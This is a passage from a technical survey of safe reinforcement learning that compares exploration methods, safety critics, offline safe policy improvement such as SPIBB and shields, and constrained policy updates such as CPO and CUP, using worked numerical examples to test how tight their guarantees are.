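At these shares, the learner would need about 5,000 rounds to collect the 3,745 plays, and would play the baseline in only a quarter of those rounds. Randomising also teaches the learner faster than playing weaker versions does. Playing A in a quarter of rounds has the same expected cost as playing a quarter-strength version every time, but yields four times as much information under the linear model with equal noise. However, the operator has to accept occasional plays of an action that may be unsafe.

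The set can shrink, because a run of high observed costs can raise w and remove a policy that the learner had already admitted. The set may also exclude the best safe policy, so a learner that always picked the best-looking policy in it might stop exploring too soon. OPLB counters this by enlarging the optimistic allowance on reward while leaving the allowance on cost unchanged, which makes uncertain policies near the edge of the set look more attractive. The 2020 version multiplies the reward allowance by 1 + 2/d, which is about 34 when the margin d is 0.06. The 2024 version uses 1 + 2(1 − r₀)/d, where r₀ is the baseline's reward, so a higher baseline reward reduces the extra exploration needed. For r₀ = 0.50 and the same margin, the factor is about 18.

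Finding the best policy in the set can be hard, even when the formula for w is simple. Pacchiano and colleagues note that OPLB's optimisation may be intractable for general sets of actions. For unrelated actions, a variant called OPB reduces the optimisation to a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. LC-LUCB is also practical when the available actions lie on a finite number of lines from the baseline. On each line, the algorithm finds the furthest safe point and compares it with the baseline, because one of the two must have the highest optimistic reward.

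Pacchiano and colleagues simulated LC-LUCB with ten features and thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Averaged over ten runs, it satisfied the constraint at all three thresholds and had lower regret than an earlier algorithm based on random sampling. Learning was slowest at the lowest threshold, where the baseline's margin was smallest.

### When safety depends on what happens next

In a decision process with many steps, an action can be harmless at first and lead to harm later. A driver who pulls out to overtake does no immediate damage but may then meet an oncoming car. SLUCB-QVI checks only the expected cost of the current step. This is enough for its constraint because Amani and colleagues assume a known safe action in every state, so the learner can continue safely wherever it ends up. The assumption rules out states with no safe action, such as when a car is already too close to an obstacle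 to stop.

When the threshold applies to a whole episode, the learner has to add an action's immediate cost to the expected cost of everything that follows, which depends on the policy's later choices. For example, overtaking may be safe if the policy pulls back in when another car appears, but unsafe if it accelerates. The learner therefore has to evaluate whole policies rather than certify actions one by one.

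The learner also has to estimate where actions lead. Suppose a new manoeuvre has no immediate cost but sometimes leads to a hazardous state, from which the expected cost is 0.8. In 200 trials, 5% end in that state. Adding an allowance for error of 0.087 gives a pessimistic probability of 0.137. Multiplying this by 0.8 gives a pessimistic cost of about 0.11, just above the threshold of 0.10. After 400 trials at the same rate, the pessimistic cost falls to 0.089 and the manoeuvre qualifies as safe. But if the only known bound on the hazardous state's cost is 1, the pessimistic probability has to be multiplied by 1 instead of 0.8, and the pessimistic cost after 400 trials is still too high, at 0.111.

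For processes with a modest number of states, the usual method repeats this calculation for all the states together. It sets w to the highest expected cost a policy could have under any costs and transition probabilities within their confidence bounds. Liu and colleagues used this principle to extend OPLB to decision processes, and MA-OPS uses it to certify a new baseline. The method relies on visiting the same states many times, but a robot whose position and speed vary continuously may never return to exactly the same state.

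### Checking a policy in many sampled models

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents SBSRL, a method for continuous systems. The learner builds a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. In the theoretical version, this model is a Gaussian process, which gives each prediction a margin of error. Many systems are compatible with the same data, and finding the one in which a given policy has the highest cost is generally intractable.

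SBSRL replaces this search with a random sample. Before learning starts, it draws M possible systems from the model. After each episode, it clips their predictions to the range consistent with the new data. A policy belongs to the estimated safe set if its expected cost is at most τ − Δ in all M systems. The pessimistic cost w is the highest of the M expected costs, plus Δ. The margin Δ accounts for the difference between the true system and the closest sample.

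From this set of safe policies, the learner picks the one with the highest predicted reward among those that pass through enough uncertain regions to be informative. Exploration ends when no safe policy is informative enough.

Vignola and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy in the set has a true expected cost of at most τ in every episode. The proof assumes Gaussian noise, a known limit on how far the true system can differ from the initial model, and at least one policy that has a positive margin in every system that seems possible at the start. Such policies serve as the baseline and remain in the set throughout.

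A second theorem describes how far the set can grow. After a finite number of episodes, the learner has a policy almost as good as any it can reach from the initial safe policies by a continuous path on which every policy is safe with some margin. This condition corresponds to star-convexity. SBSRL uses deterministic policies, so it cannot cross a gap between two groups of safe policies by mixing them.

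The number of samples is the weak point. One of the M systems must lie within a distance ζ of the true one at every state and action. If each sample has a probability q of being that close, all M miss with probability (1 − q)ᴹ. Thirty samples keep this below 5% only if q is at least 9.5%. The required distance can be tiny, because

Δ = ζ√k H²C/σ,

where k is the number of state variables, H the number of steps, C the highest cost per step and σ the standard deviation of the noise. With four variables, 100 steps, costs of up to 1 and noise of 0.1, a baseline margin of 1 requires ζ below 0.000005. A random draw will almost never come so close. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the number of samples in their theorem can be large, and report that far fewer are enough in practice.

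In experiments with Gaussian processes, SBSRL used 30 samples on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a moving cart. Over five runs of each task, it stayed within the limit in every episode and came close to the best possible reward. A version that checked only the average model broke the limit in both tasks, so checking the spread of models matters. But the main experiments drew new errors at every time step, a shortcut that the theory does not cover. In a separate comparison, the sampling method from the theory also had no violations. A third method, which drew new systems after each episode, had small violations on the cart task, with an average worst excess of 0.025 over a threshold of 1.5.

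For larger problems, Vignola and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with five neural networks, but their proofs do not cover this version. They trained it on 25,000 recorded steps from a safe policy, then had it drive a remote-controlled race car around an obstacle for 75 episodes. The safety cost was the energy lost in collisions, with a threshold that permitted light contact. Averaged over three runs, the car stayed within the threshold and earned more reward than under its starting policy. A version that checked only the average prediction had higher safety costs. On five simulated tasks with 25 runs each, the method stayed within the limit in every episode. These are the most realistic results of the methods considered here, but they show only that five networks were enough on these tasks.

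### Predicting failure with a safety critic

A learner can also predict danger directly, without a model of the system. A safety critic is a learned function that estimates the probability of eventual failure if the learner takes a given action in a given state and then follows its current policy. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network as a safety critic in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*. Their critic needs only a yes-or-no signal that a failure has occurred, such as a robot falling over.

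A critic trained only to fit observed failures can underestimate the risk of unfamiliar actions. Bharadhwaj and colleagues add a training term that raises the predicted risk of actions the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions in the data. The two effects roughly cancel where the policy repeats familiar behaviour, but the predicted risk rises where the policy departs from the data.

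Before each step, the learner draws an action from its policy and rejects it if the predicted risk is above

ε = (1 − γ)(τ − recent failure rate).

Here τ is the highest acceptable probability of failure in an episode, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that gives later steps less weight. The experiments used γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.03. With these values and a recent failure rate of 1%, an action's predicted risk must be at most 0.0002. If the recent failure rate is above τ, ε is negative, so no probability can satisfy the test. In practice the learner draws up to 100 actions, and if all fail the test, it takes the one with the lowest predicted risk.

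Bharadhwaj and colleagues proved an upper bound on the failure probability after each policy update. The bound starts from τ, adds terms for sampling error and for the change in the policy, and subtracts a term for the critic's overestimation of risk. It therefore stays below τ only if the overestimation term is larger than the other two combined. With γ = 0.99, the limit on policy change used in the experiments, and the only general limit they give on changes in risk, the term for policy change can reach 2,800. To cancel that, the critic would have to overestimate risk by 28 on average, but its predictions cannot exceed 1. So at these settings the theorem gives no useful guarantee unless each update barely changes the risk in any state.

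The case for the critic therefore rests on experiments. Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested it on five simulated tasks, including steering around traps, pushing a block with a robot arm and walking on four legs. It reduced the failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, with similar or better reward. But even with τ set to zero, the learner failed quite often early in training, when the critic was still inaccurate. Average failures fell below the chosen threshold after about 500 episodes. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not hold in this early phase, and that a learner without prior knowledge must fail a few times to learn what failure is.

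An operator with a baseline might run the baseline whenever all 100 actions fail the test, instead of choosing the least risky action. This would probably help, but the bound c₀ alone does not make it safe, because c₀ applies only to episodes in which the baseline acts from the first step. It does not cover episodes in which the baseline takes over halfway, in a state it would never have reached by itself.

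## Staying with the baseline where data are scarce

The learners described so far could try an action and observe the result, but some operators cannot allow this. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a hospital cannot run new experiments on past patients and has to improve its treatment policy from existing records. In this setting, called offline reinforcement learning, the learner receives a fixed dataset, and usually the baseline policy that produced it, and has to propose a candidate policy without trying any actions.

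If the baseline never took an action in some state, the data contain no information about that action there. If it took the action only a few times, a learner that simply maximises estimated reward may choose the action because those few attempts happened to turn out well. In farming or medicine, the learner can't correct the mistake early because a policy's effects may take years to appear.

### How SPIBB builds a policy

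Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, proposed an algorithm, SPIBB, that changes the baseline only where the data are plentiful. It has six steps:

1. Count how often each state-action pair, meaning a particular action in a particular state, appears in the dataset.
2. Build a model of the environment from the average rewards and the observed frequencies of each next state.
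3. Mark every pair with fewer visits than a chosen cutoff as uncertain.
4. Starting from the baseline policy, use the model to estimate the value of each action, meaning the total reward expected from taking it and then following the current policy.
5. In each state, give every uncertain action the same probability as under the baseline. Give all the remaining probability to the well-observed action with the highest estimated value.
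6. Re-estimate the values under the new policy and repeat step 5 until the policy stops changing.

The table shows step 5 for one state with four actions and a cutoff of 10. The values and baseline probabilities come from an example by Laroche and colleagues, and the visit counts are illustrative. The last two columns show looser versions of the rule.

| Action | Visits | Estimated value | Baseline | SPIBB | Lower-only variant | Soft version |
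|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 16 | 2 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 12 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Average estimated value | | | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.3 |

Actions 1 and 4 have fewer than 10 visits, so they keep their baseline probabilities of 0.10 and 0.20. The other 0.70 goes to action 3, which has a higher estimated value than action 2. A learner that ignored the counts would always choose action 4, even though its estimated value is based on only eight visits.

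It makes sense to keep playing action 1, even though it looks bad, because the baseline produced the data. The records therefore show what happens on average when a policy takes the rare actions at the baseline's rates. The safety proof relies on this by treating a well-observed action, together with any rare actions that the baseline takes straight afterwards, as one longer action. The dataset contains enough examples of these longer actions, so the proof needs no separate estimate for each rare action. If the operator has the records but no explicit baseline, the learner can estimate the baseline's probabilities from the records, as in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019).

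### Two looser rules

Laroche and colleagues also tested a variant that can lower the probability of an uncertain action but not raise it. The learner goes through the actions from the highest estimated value to the lowest. An uncertain action gets at most its baseline probability, and the first well-observed action gets all the remaining probability. In the example, action 4 gets 0.20 and action 3 gets 0.80, which leaves nothing for actions 1 and 2.

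This variant drops actions that look bad even when there is little data on them, and the safety proof no longer applies. But in most of the experiments it performed better than the original and was safer. The original may still be preferable if the new policy will collect the next dataset, because the variant stops gathering data on the actions it drops.

Both rules treat 8 visits and 12 visits as completely different. The soft version, Soft-SPIBB, which Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) introduced in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, instead gives each state a budget for change:

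sum over actions of (error × change in probability) ≤ budget.

The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of visits, and the table sets it to 1/√visits, with a budget of 0.2. Increases and decreases in an action's probability both count as positive changes. Action 4 has almost as much data as action 3 and a higher estimated value, so the learner uses the budget to move probability from actions 1 and 2 to action 4.

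The soft version has a weaker theoretical basis. Nadjahi and colleagues proved a limit on the loss after a single round of improvement, but their proof for repeated rounds needed an extra assumption. In *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) showed that the claim that the soft version is provably safe does not hold. They developed corrected versions that are provably safe, but found that even these need huge amounts of data for the guarantee to be useful.

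### The cutoff in theory and in practice

The choice of cutoff determines how much SPIBB can change. Laroche and colleagues start from a result for the case where every pair has at least N visits, with

N = 8V² / (g²(1 − γ)²) × log(2SA·2ˢ/δ).

Here V is the largest possible magnitude of the return (the total discounted reward), g is the tolerated loss relative to the baseline, γ is the discount factor, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the accepted probability of failure.

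A problem might have 25 states, 4 actions, a discount of 0.95, returns of at most 1, a tolerance of 0.1 and a failure probability of 5%. The fraction is then 320,000 and the logarithm is 25.6, so N is about 8.2 million visits to every state-action pair. Halving the tolerance would quadruple N. The discount matters just as much because model errors accumulate over an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) = 20 steps, which the formula squares.

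SPIBB's own theorem also covers datasets in which some state-action pairs fall below the cutoff, but its error term is twice as large. If the improvement that the model predicts is not counted, the theorem requires four times as many visits, or about 33 million. Laroche and colleagues suspect that the doubling is unnecessary but have not proved it.

The experiments used cutoffs such as 5, 10 and 20. With a cutoff of 10 and the other numbers unchanged, the theorem's bound on the new policy's loss relative to the baseline is about 181, minus the predicted improvement. Two returns between −1 and 1 can differ by at most 2, so the theorem guarantees nothing at this cutoff.

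Later work has only partly narrowed the gap. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) derives a tighter bound, which *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) describes as the best known. For the numbers above, it reduces the 33 million visits to about 13 million. Engelen and colleagues further reduce the data needed by pooling records. For example, if a robot slips with the same unknown probability in every square of a grid, a slip in one square is evidence about all the others. They also remove actions that could not be part of an optimal policy whatever the probabilities are.

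In experiments, these techniques made SPIBB several orders of magnitude more data-efficient while keeping the same guarantee, but they require the operator to know in advance which probabilities are equal. Even if all 100 pairs in the example could share their records, each would still need about 130,000 visits. In practice, researchers set the cutoff by hand, so the case for SPIBB rests mainly on experiments.

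### The gridworld experiment

Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on a 5 × 5 grid. The learner starts in the bottom left corner and receives a reward of 1 on reaching the top right. Each move goes in the chosen direction with probability 75%, in the opposite direction with probability 5%, and to each side with probability 10%. With a discount of 0.95, the baseline earns 0.4 and the best possible policy earns 0.6.

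Every algorithm trained a policy on each of 100,000 generated datasets at each dataset size, from 10 to 10,000 recorded journeys. Each policy's performance in the true environment was then calculated. The results include the average over all runs and the average over the worst 1% (1,000 runs). The second average shows how badly an unlucky dataset can mislead an algorithm.

Ordinary offline learning earned more than 0.4 on average but well below 0.6, and more data did not always help. Its worst 1% of runs did very poorly, sometimes even with very large datasets. The baseline takes some actions so rarely that even a large dataset may contain only one or two examples of each, and a lucky example can make a bad action look excellent. Microsoft Research's *Reliability in Reinforcement Learning* compares this to exploiting glitches in a game, except that these glitches exist only in the learner's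 model.

The lower-only variant had one of the two highest averages, and its worst 1% of runs averaged above 0.4. The original SPIBB was slightly behind on both measures. In its worst 1% of runs, it fell a little below the baseline only with a low cutoff and datasets of 10 journeys. With a cutoff of 20, both versions were safe and more cautious, and still came close to 0.6 on large datasets. Another method, which subtracts a penalty from the reward of rarely seen actions, matched the variant's average but had some very bad runs on small datasets and worked well only within a narrow range of penalties.

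These results are far better than the theory can explain. A return of 0.4 corresponds to a journey of about 19 steps, so the largest datasets held roughly 200,000 steps. This is 2,000 per state-action pair, about one four-thousandth of the 8.2 million visits given by the formula.

The proof assumes that the baseline collected the data. When a uniformly random policy collected the data instead, SPIBB and its variant still beat the other methods, but they were not completely safe when the cutoff was 10 or less and the dataset had at most 20 journeys.

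How much SPIBB helps also depends on the quality of the baseline. Laroche and colleagues tested it in random environments with 50 states, using baselines of varying strength. With a weak baseline, ordinary learning was safer than SPIBB and performed better on average, because SPIBB stayed too close to the baseline when data were scarce. With a strong baseline, only SPIBB and its variant avoided serious losses in the worst 1% of runs. Nadjahi and colleagues found that an efficient form of the soft version outperformed both SPIBB and its variant in such environments, on average and in the worst 1% of runs.

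Exact counts don't work when states vary continuously. For a simulated helicopter, Laroche and colleagues replaced the count with a sum of similarities between the current state and the recorded states in which the baseline took the same action, although no proof covers this version of SPIBB. They then trained neural networks on datasets of 10,000 to 30,000 steps. Ordinary learning did much worse than the baseline on average. The SPIBB version beat the baseline on average, and with a cutoff of at least 8 it also beat it in the worst 10% of runs.

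### Safe in reward, unsafe in cost

In all these results, "safe" means that the new policy earns at least about as much reward as the baseline. Like the reward requirement of Wu and colleagues, this definition does not limit a separate safety cost.

In the three-action example, suppose the operator's current policy plays the original baseline action in 95% of rounds and action B in the other 5%. Its expected cost is about 0.051, well below the threshold of 0.10, and its expected reward is 0.52 a round. In 100 recorded rounds, B appears about 5 times. This is below a cutoff of 10, so SPIBB leaves B at 5% and the cost stays at 0.051. In 1,000 recorded rounds, B appears about 50 times and counts as well observed. Because B also has the highest reward, SPIBB then plays it in every round. The reward rises to 0.90, which is a safe improvement in SPIBB's sense, but the cost rises to 0.25, so the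 additional data has led to a less safe candidate policy.

One response is to subtract a penalty for cost from the reward. With a penalty weight of 1, B scores 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65 and the baseline action scores 0.46, so SPIBB would still choose B. The baseline action scores higher only if the weight exceeds 1.9, and an operator who does not know the costs cannot calculate that weight. *EpiFlow* (2026) notes that many offline methods treat safety as a soft constraint, which may permit violations. It instead treats unsafe states as a hard limit, and had almost no violations in simulated tasks such as boat navigation.

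*Multi-Objective SPIBB* (2021) extends SPIBB and its soft version to several objectives, with an explicit constraint for each objective that needs a guarantee. In the example, the learner could require the whole policy's pessimistic cost to be at most τ. With 50 records of B and an average cost of 0.25, Hoeffding's inequality gives B a pessimistic cost of 0.42 at 95% confidence. If the baseline action's cost is known to be 0.04, the learner can play B in up to about 16% of rounds, three times the current share, without exceeding τ.

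### Blocking risky actions with a shield

Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, start from the same criticism of SPIBB. Their remedy is a shield, a rule that removes risky actions before the learner starts to optimise. The operator marks some states as unsafe, such as holes in the ice on a frozen lake, and others as targets. The operator must also know which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. The method then has five steps:

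1. Estimate the probability of each possible transition from the dataset and put a confidence interval around it.
2. For each action, calculate the probability of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state. Assume the least favourable transition probabilities within the intervals, and the safest available choices after this action.
3. Block the action if the resulting probability of failure exceeds a limit, θ.
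4. Remove the blocked actions from the baseline and divide their probability equally among the allowed actions in the same state.
5. Run SPIBB with this shielded baseline, treating the blocked actions as uncertain. They keep the shielded baseline's probability, which is zero.

The original baseline no longer has to be safe, because step 4 repairs it. If every state has at least one allowed action, then with high probability over the data, every allowed action has a true failure probability of at most θ when followed by the safest choices.

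The shield judges each action as if the safest choices will follow it, but SPIBB picks the allowed actions with the highest estimated reward. Suppose the shield's risk limit θ is 20% and a route offers five shortcuts in a row, each with a 10% risk of failure and a perfectly safe alternative. The shield allows every shortcut, because each one followed by safe choices fails only 10% of the time. A policy that takes all five fails 41% of the time. Galesloot and colleagues acknowledge that the shield ignores past risk to keep the calculation manageable. Their guarantee is therefore weaker than a limit on the expected cost of a whole episode.

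The experiments compared SPIBB and a second algorithm, which penalises uncertain estimates, with and without the shield on four tasks. Each experiment used 1,000 separate training datasets. The shielded versions generally did better with small datasets, both on average and in the worst 1% of runs, but the difference mostly disappeared with large ones.

The largest gain came in a version of Pacman with about 118,000 states, where the player must cross a maze without meeting two ghosts. At every dataset size, the worst 1% of runs with the shield did better than the average run without it. On the frozen lake, the shielded methods almost never produced a policy with a negative reward, which would mean that the policy had some chance of falling into a hole. With little data, they learned to avoid the holes but not to reach the goal.

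The improvement is convincing, but the guarantee probably explains little of it. The frozen lake has 64 states, 4 actions per state and up to 3 outcomes per action, so at most 768 transitions. At the 90% confidence level used in the experiments, each state-action pair needs about 120 visits before the margin of error on its transition probabilities falls to 0.2. With 3 visits, the cutoff for this task, the margin exceeds 1 and the interval excludes almost nothing. The worst case then looks so bad that a state may have no allowed action. When this happens, Galesloot and colleagues allow the action closest to the limit and any others nearly as good. Their theorem does not cover this sensible fallback, which matters most with small datasets, where the shield helped most.

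The tasks also gave every unsafe state a negative reward, so avoiding harm increased reward. The experiments did not test the harder case in which the most rewarding action is harmful, though Galesloot and colleagues point out that a shield can block actions with a high reward and a small risk. With a fixed θ, the shielded baseline's performance declined on some tasks as more data narrowed the intervals and more actions passed the test.

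### Returning uncertain cases to the baseline

A visit count is a crude measure of uncertainty because identifying the better of two actions takes far more records when they are almost equal than when one is much better. In *Policy Learning with Abstention*, Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026) let the learner abstain and defer to the baseline when the data do not show which action is better.

The method covers single-step decisions between two options, such as whether to give a patient a treatment. It uses records of each patient's characteristics, the option chosen and the outcome. Every kind of patient must have had a reasonable chance of receiving either option.

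The learner first finds the policy with the highest estimated reward in a fixed class, such as simple decision trees. It then collects all the policies that do almost as well on the same data. For each one, it creates a version that abstains wherever the policy disagrees with the best one. Using fresh data, it picks the version with the highest reward, where an abstention is assigned the average reward of the two options plus a small bonus. A larger bonus leads to more abstentions.

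To produce a usable policy, the learner replaces every abstention with the baseline's choice and tests the result on held-out records. It accepts the new policy only if a lower confidence bound on the improvement over the baseline is above zero. Sawarni and colleagues try five bonuses from 0 to 0.20 in increasing order and return the first policy that passes. They divide the permitted error of 5% equally among the five tests.

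Returning cases to the baseline makes the test easier to pass, because the two policies then agree on those cases, which add no noise to the comparison. Suppose a new rule improves the outcome by 0.2 for 10% of patients and makes no difference to the rest, and the measured difference has a standard deviation of 1 wherever the policies disagree. If the new policy departs from the baseline for everyone, the average improvement is 0.02, and a typical result passes only with about 13,600 test records. Departing only for the 10% who benefit gives the same average improvement but reduces the number of records needed to about 1,400.

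In simulations with more than 2,000 repetitions, the method returned a policy worse than the baseline at most 5% of the time, as intended. With 1,000 records or more, it found improvements more often than the alternatives, and its accepted policies had the largest average gain. With 500 records or fewer, a simpler method that picks the policy with the highest estimated reward and tests it once did better, probably because splitting a small dataset several ways leaves too little data for each stage.

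All the data were synthetic, and the confidence bound relies on a normal approximation, which is less reliable when samples are small or harms are rare. The restriction to one step is a more serious limitation because, in a longer process, an early choice changes which states come later, so the learner cannot compare the two policies case by case.

Like SPIBB's guarantee, the test concerns reward, but an operator could add a second test for safety cost. The learner would compute the candidate's pessimistic cost on the same held-out records and reject the candidate if this cost exceeds τ. The two tests would have to split the permitted error, and the cost test would need many records if the harm is rare and the threshold is low.

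## Limiting how far each update moves the policy

In a process with many steps, changing the policy also changes which states the learner visits. Estimates that are accurate for the current policy can then be badly wrong for the new one. One remedy is to keep each update small.

### Why a large update can go wrong

Suppose a delivery robot can take the main road or an alley, and can drive through the alley slowly or fast. The expected safety cost of a trip is 0.04 on the main road, 0.04 in the alley at low speed and 0.40 in the alley at high speed. The current policy takes the alley on 1% of trips and always drives slowly there. The learner considers two changes that would each save time: always taking the alley, and driving fast whenever the robot is in the alley.

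Each change looks acceptable compared with the current policy. Taking the alley adds no cost if the robot still drives slowly there. Driving fast adds 0.36 to the cost of each alley trip, but only 1% of trips use the alley, so the average cost rises by 0.0036. The predicted cost of making both changes is therefore 0.0436, well below the threshold of 0.10, but the true cost is 0.40.

The individual costs in this example are all correct, but the prediction fails because it weights the cost of fast driving by how often the current policy enters the alley. The new policy enters it on every trip. As *Safe Policy Iteration* explains, the values estimated for one policy are a good guide to another only if the two policies visit similar states.

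For reward, the danger comes from errors in the estimates. If the learner knew the exact value of every action in every state, switching to the best action everywhere could never reduce total reward. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) notes that this guarantee no longer holds when the learner approximates the values, and that training can then oscillate or diverge. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) gives an example in which a learned model assigns a reward of 20 to a region where every true reward is negative. The current policy almost never enters this region, so the error barely affects the model's average accuracy, but a policy optimised in the model goes straight there.

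The robot can reduce the problem by changing its policy only partly. For example, at each decision it could follow the new policy with probability α and the current policy otherwise.

| α | Predicted cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.040 | 0.044 |
| 0.2 | 0.041 | 0.055 |
| 0.4 | 0.041 | 0.098 |
| 1 | 0.044 | 0.400 |

Doubling α quadruples the prediction error, because each extra high-speed trip requires departing from the current policy twice, first by entering the alley and then by driving fast. The predicted gain in reward grows only in proportion to α, so with a small enough step the gain outweighs the error.

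### Conservative policy iteration

Kakade and Langford built their 2002 algorithm on this idea. The learner estimates the value of each action under the current policy and finds the greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest estimate. It then moves only a fraction α of the way:

new policy = (1 − α) × current policy + α × greedy policy.

Choosing α requires knowing how much reward the update could lose. The advantage of an action is the extra total reward expected from taking it once and then returning to the current policy. Let G be the advantage of the greedy policy's actions, averaged over the states the current policy visits. Let M be the largest absolute value of the greedy policy's average advantage in any single state. The average advantage in a state can be negative because the policy is greedy only with respect to estimates.

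After t steps, the probability that the learner has not yet followed the greedy policy is (1 − α)ᵗ. In that case it is in the kind of state that the current policy would have reached, so the old average applies. Otherwise it could be anywhere. In the worst case the next greedy action loses M where the old data predicted a gain of M, an error of 2M. The learner takes that greedy action only with probability α, so the error at step t is at most 2αM(1 − (1 − α)ᵗ). Adding up the gains and errors over all steps, with discount γ, gives

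V_r(new) − V_r(current) ≥ α/(1 − γ) × [G − 2αγM/(1 − γ(1 − α))].

Replacing the last denominator by 1 − γ weakens the bound slightly but makes it easy to maximise. The best fraction is then

α = (1 − γ)G/(4γM),

which guarantees an improvement of at least G²/(8γM).

Suppose γ = 0.99, G = 0.1 and M = 1. The best fraction is about 0.00025, so the new policy follows the greedy policy in about one decision out of 4,000. This guarantees an improvement of about 0.0013. The bound guarantees no improvement for fractions above about 0.0005. If the visited states did not change, switching completely to the greedy policy would gain G/(1 − γ) = 10. Gaining 10 at 0.0013 per update would take about 8,000 updates, even if the average advantage stayed at 0.1.

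The learner must also estimate G accurately, and the mixture is awkward when the policy is a neural network. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* points out that no version of the algorithm yet kept its guarantee for each update when values were approximated.

To keep total reward from falling, conservative policy iteration uses the fraction α to mix the greedy policy with the current one, which changes after every update. The baseline weight λ is used to mix the candidate with a fixed policy of known safety cost, to keep the expected safety cost within τ. A small α does not ensure that the safety cost stays within τ, because the current policy may be unsafe.

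### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, extended the argument to a separate safety cost. Their algorithm, CPO, trains a neural network policy and limits how far it can move using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that equals zero when they are identical. Each update has four steps:

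1. Run the current policy and record the rewards and costs.
2. Use these records to predict how small changes to the network would affect total reward and total cost, assuming that the new policy visits the same states.
3. Choose the change with the highest predicted reward, subject to two limits: the predicted cost must be at most τ, and the average KL divergence from the current policy must be at most κ. If no change satisfies both, choose one that only reduces cost.
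4. If the new policy fails either limit on the recorded data, shrink the change until it passes.

In the robot example, the cost limit alone would accept the complete change, because the predicted cost is only 0.0436. The divergence limit is therefore essential. Achiam and colleagues proved that the true cost after an update satisfies

V_c(new) ≤ τ + √(2κ) γM_c/(1 − γ)²,

where M_c is the counterpart of M for cost: the largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy has in any state. The last term is the worst possible violation.

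With a discount of 0.99, a divergence limit of 0.01 and M_c = 1, the last term is 0.1414 × 0.99/0.0001, or about 1,400. If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 under any policy, so the bound guarantees nothing at these settings. To guarantee a violation of at most 1, the learner would need a divergence limit of about 0.000000005, two million times smaller.

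The theorem also assumes that the learner knows the costs and advantages exactly. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) extends CPO, and its bound loosens in the same way as the discount approaches 1. It also leaves out estimation error. Achiam and colleagues describe a stricter update that subtracts the worst-case error from the allowed cost. In theory this update never breaks the constraint, but they rejected it because its steps would be too small to be practical.

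Another weakness is that CPO limits only the average divergence across states. Suppose a state accounts for 0.1% of the current policy's steps, and the policy takes some action there with probability 5%. Raising that probability to 100% would add only 0.003 to the average, less than a third of the limit of 0.01. One update can therefore completely change the policy in a rarely visited state, although the learner has little data on that state.

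CPO does much better in experiments than its bound suggests. Achiam and colleagues trained simulated robots to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone, or to collect apples while avoiding bombs. In the two simplest tasks, the average cost followed the limit almost exactly. A comparison method that adjusted a penalty on cost as it trained usually ended up within the limit but sometimes exceeded it earlier in training.

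CPO also needed an extra safety margin. In most of the tasks, Achiam and colleagues added the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state to the recorded cost, which almost completely offset the approximation errors. Without this addition, CPO nearly, but not fully, satisfied the constraint. That may be good enough for training in a simulator, but a policy held at the limit has no room for estimation error.

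### What CUP changes

CPO uses linear and quadratic approximations of an update's effect, and it solves a large system of equations for each update. *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2022) proposes CUP, an algorithm that avoids both. CUP first improves the reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the current policy. The result may break the cost limit, so CUP then looks for the nearest policy whose predicted cost, plus an allowance for the size of the change, is within the limit. Both steps use ordinary gradient descent.

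CUP also estimates advantage differently, combining predictions over several future steps to reduce noise. Yang, Ji and colleagues extended the theory to this estimate. A parameter between 0 and 1 controls how much weight later steps get, and at 0 their performance bound is the same as CPO's. *CUP* (2022), an earlier version of the work, claimed a bound tighter by a factor of 1/(1 − γ). That would have reduced the 1,400 in the example to 14, but the later version drops the claim.

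For other values of the parameter, the new bound grows with the number of states. With γ = 0.99 and a typical parameter value of 0.95, the factor multiplying the policy change is larger than CPO's when there are more than 21 states. CUP therefore improves computation and estimation, but not provable safety on realistic problems.

In experiments on simulated walking and swimming robots, CUP's average cost over ten runs was below the limit at the end of training in all five tasks, while CPO's exceeded it in three. CUP also had the highest reward in four of the five. These averages do not show how often the cost exceeded the limit earlier in training. *CSPO* (2026) describes CUP's second step as a projection onto a linearised version of the constraint, so the result is reliable only close to the current policy.

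### Limiting the change in every state

Delgrange and colleagues replace the average divergence with a limit on every action in every state. An action's new probability divided by its current one must lie between 2 − C and C, where C is a number between 1 and 2. With C = 1.1, for example, an action with a probability of 20% must stay between 18% and 22%. One update therefore cannot completely change the policy's behavior in any state, even one it rarely visits. An action with zero probability stays at zero, so the initial policy must give every action a nonzero probability.

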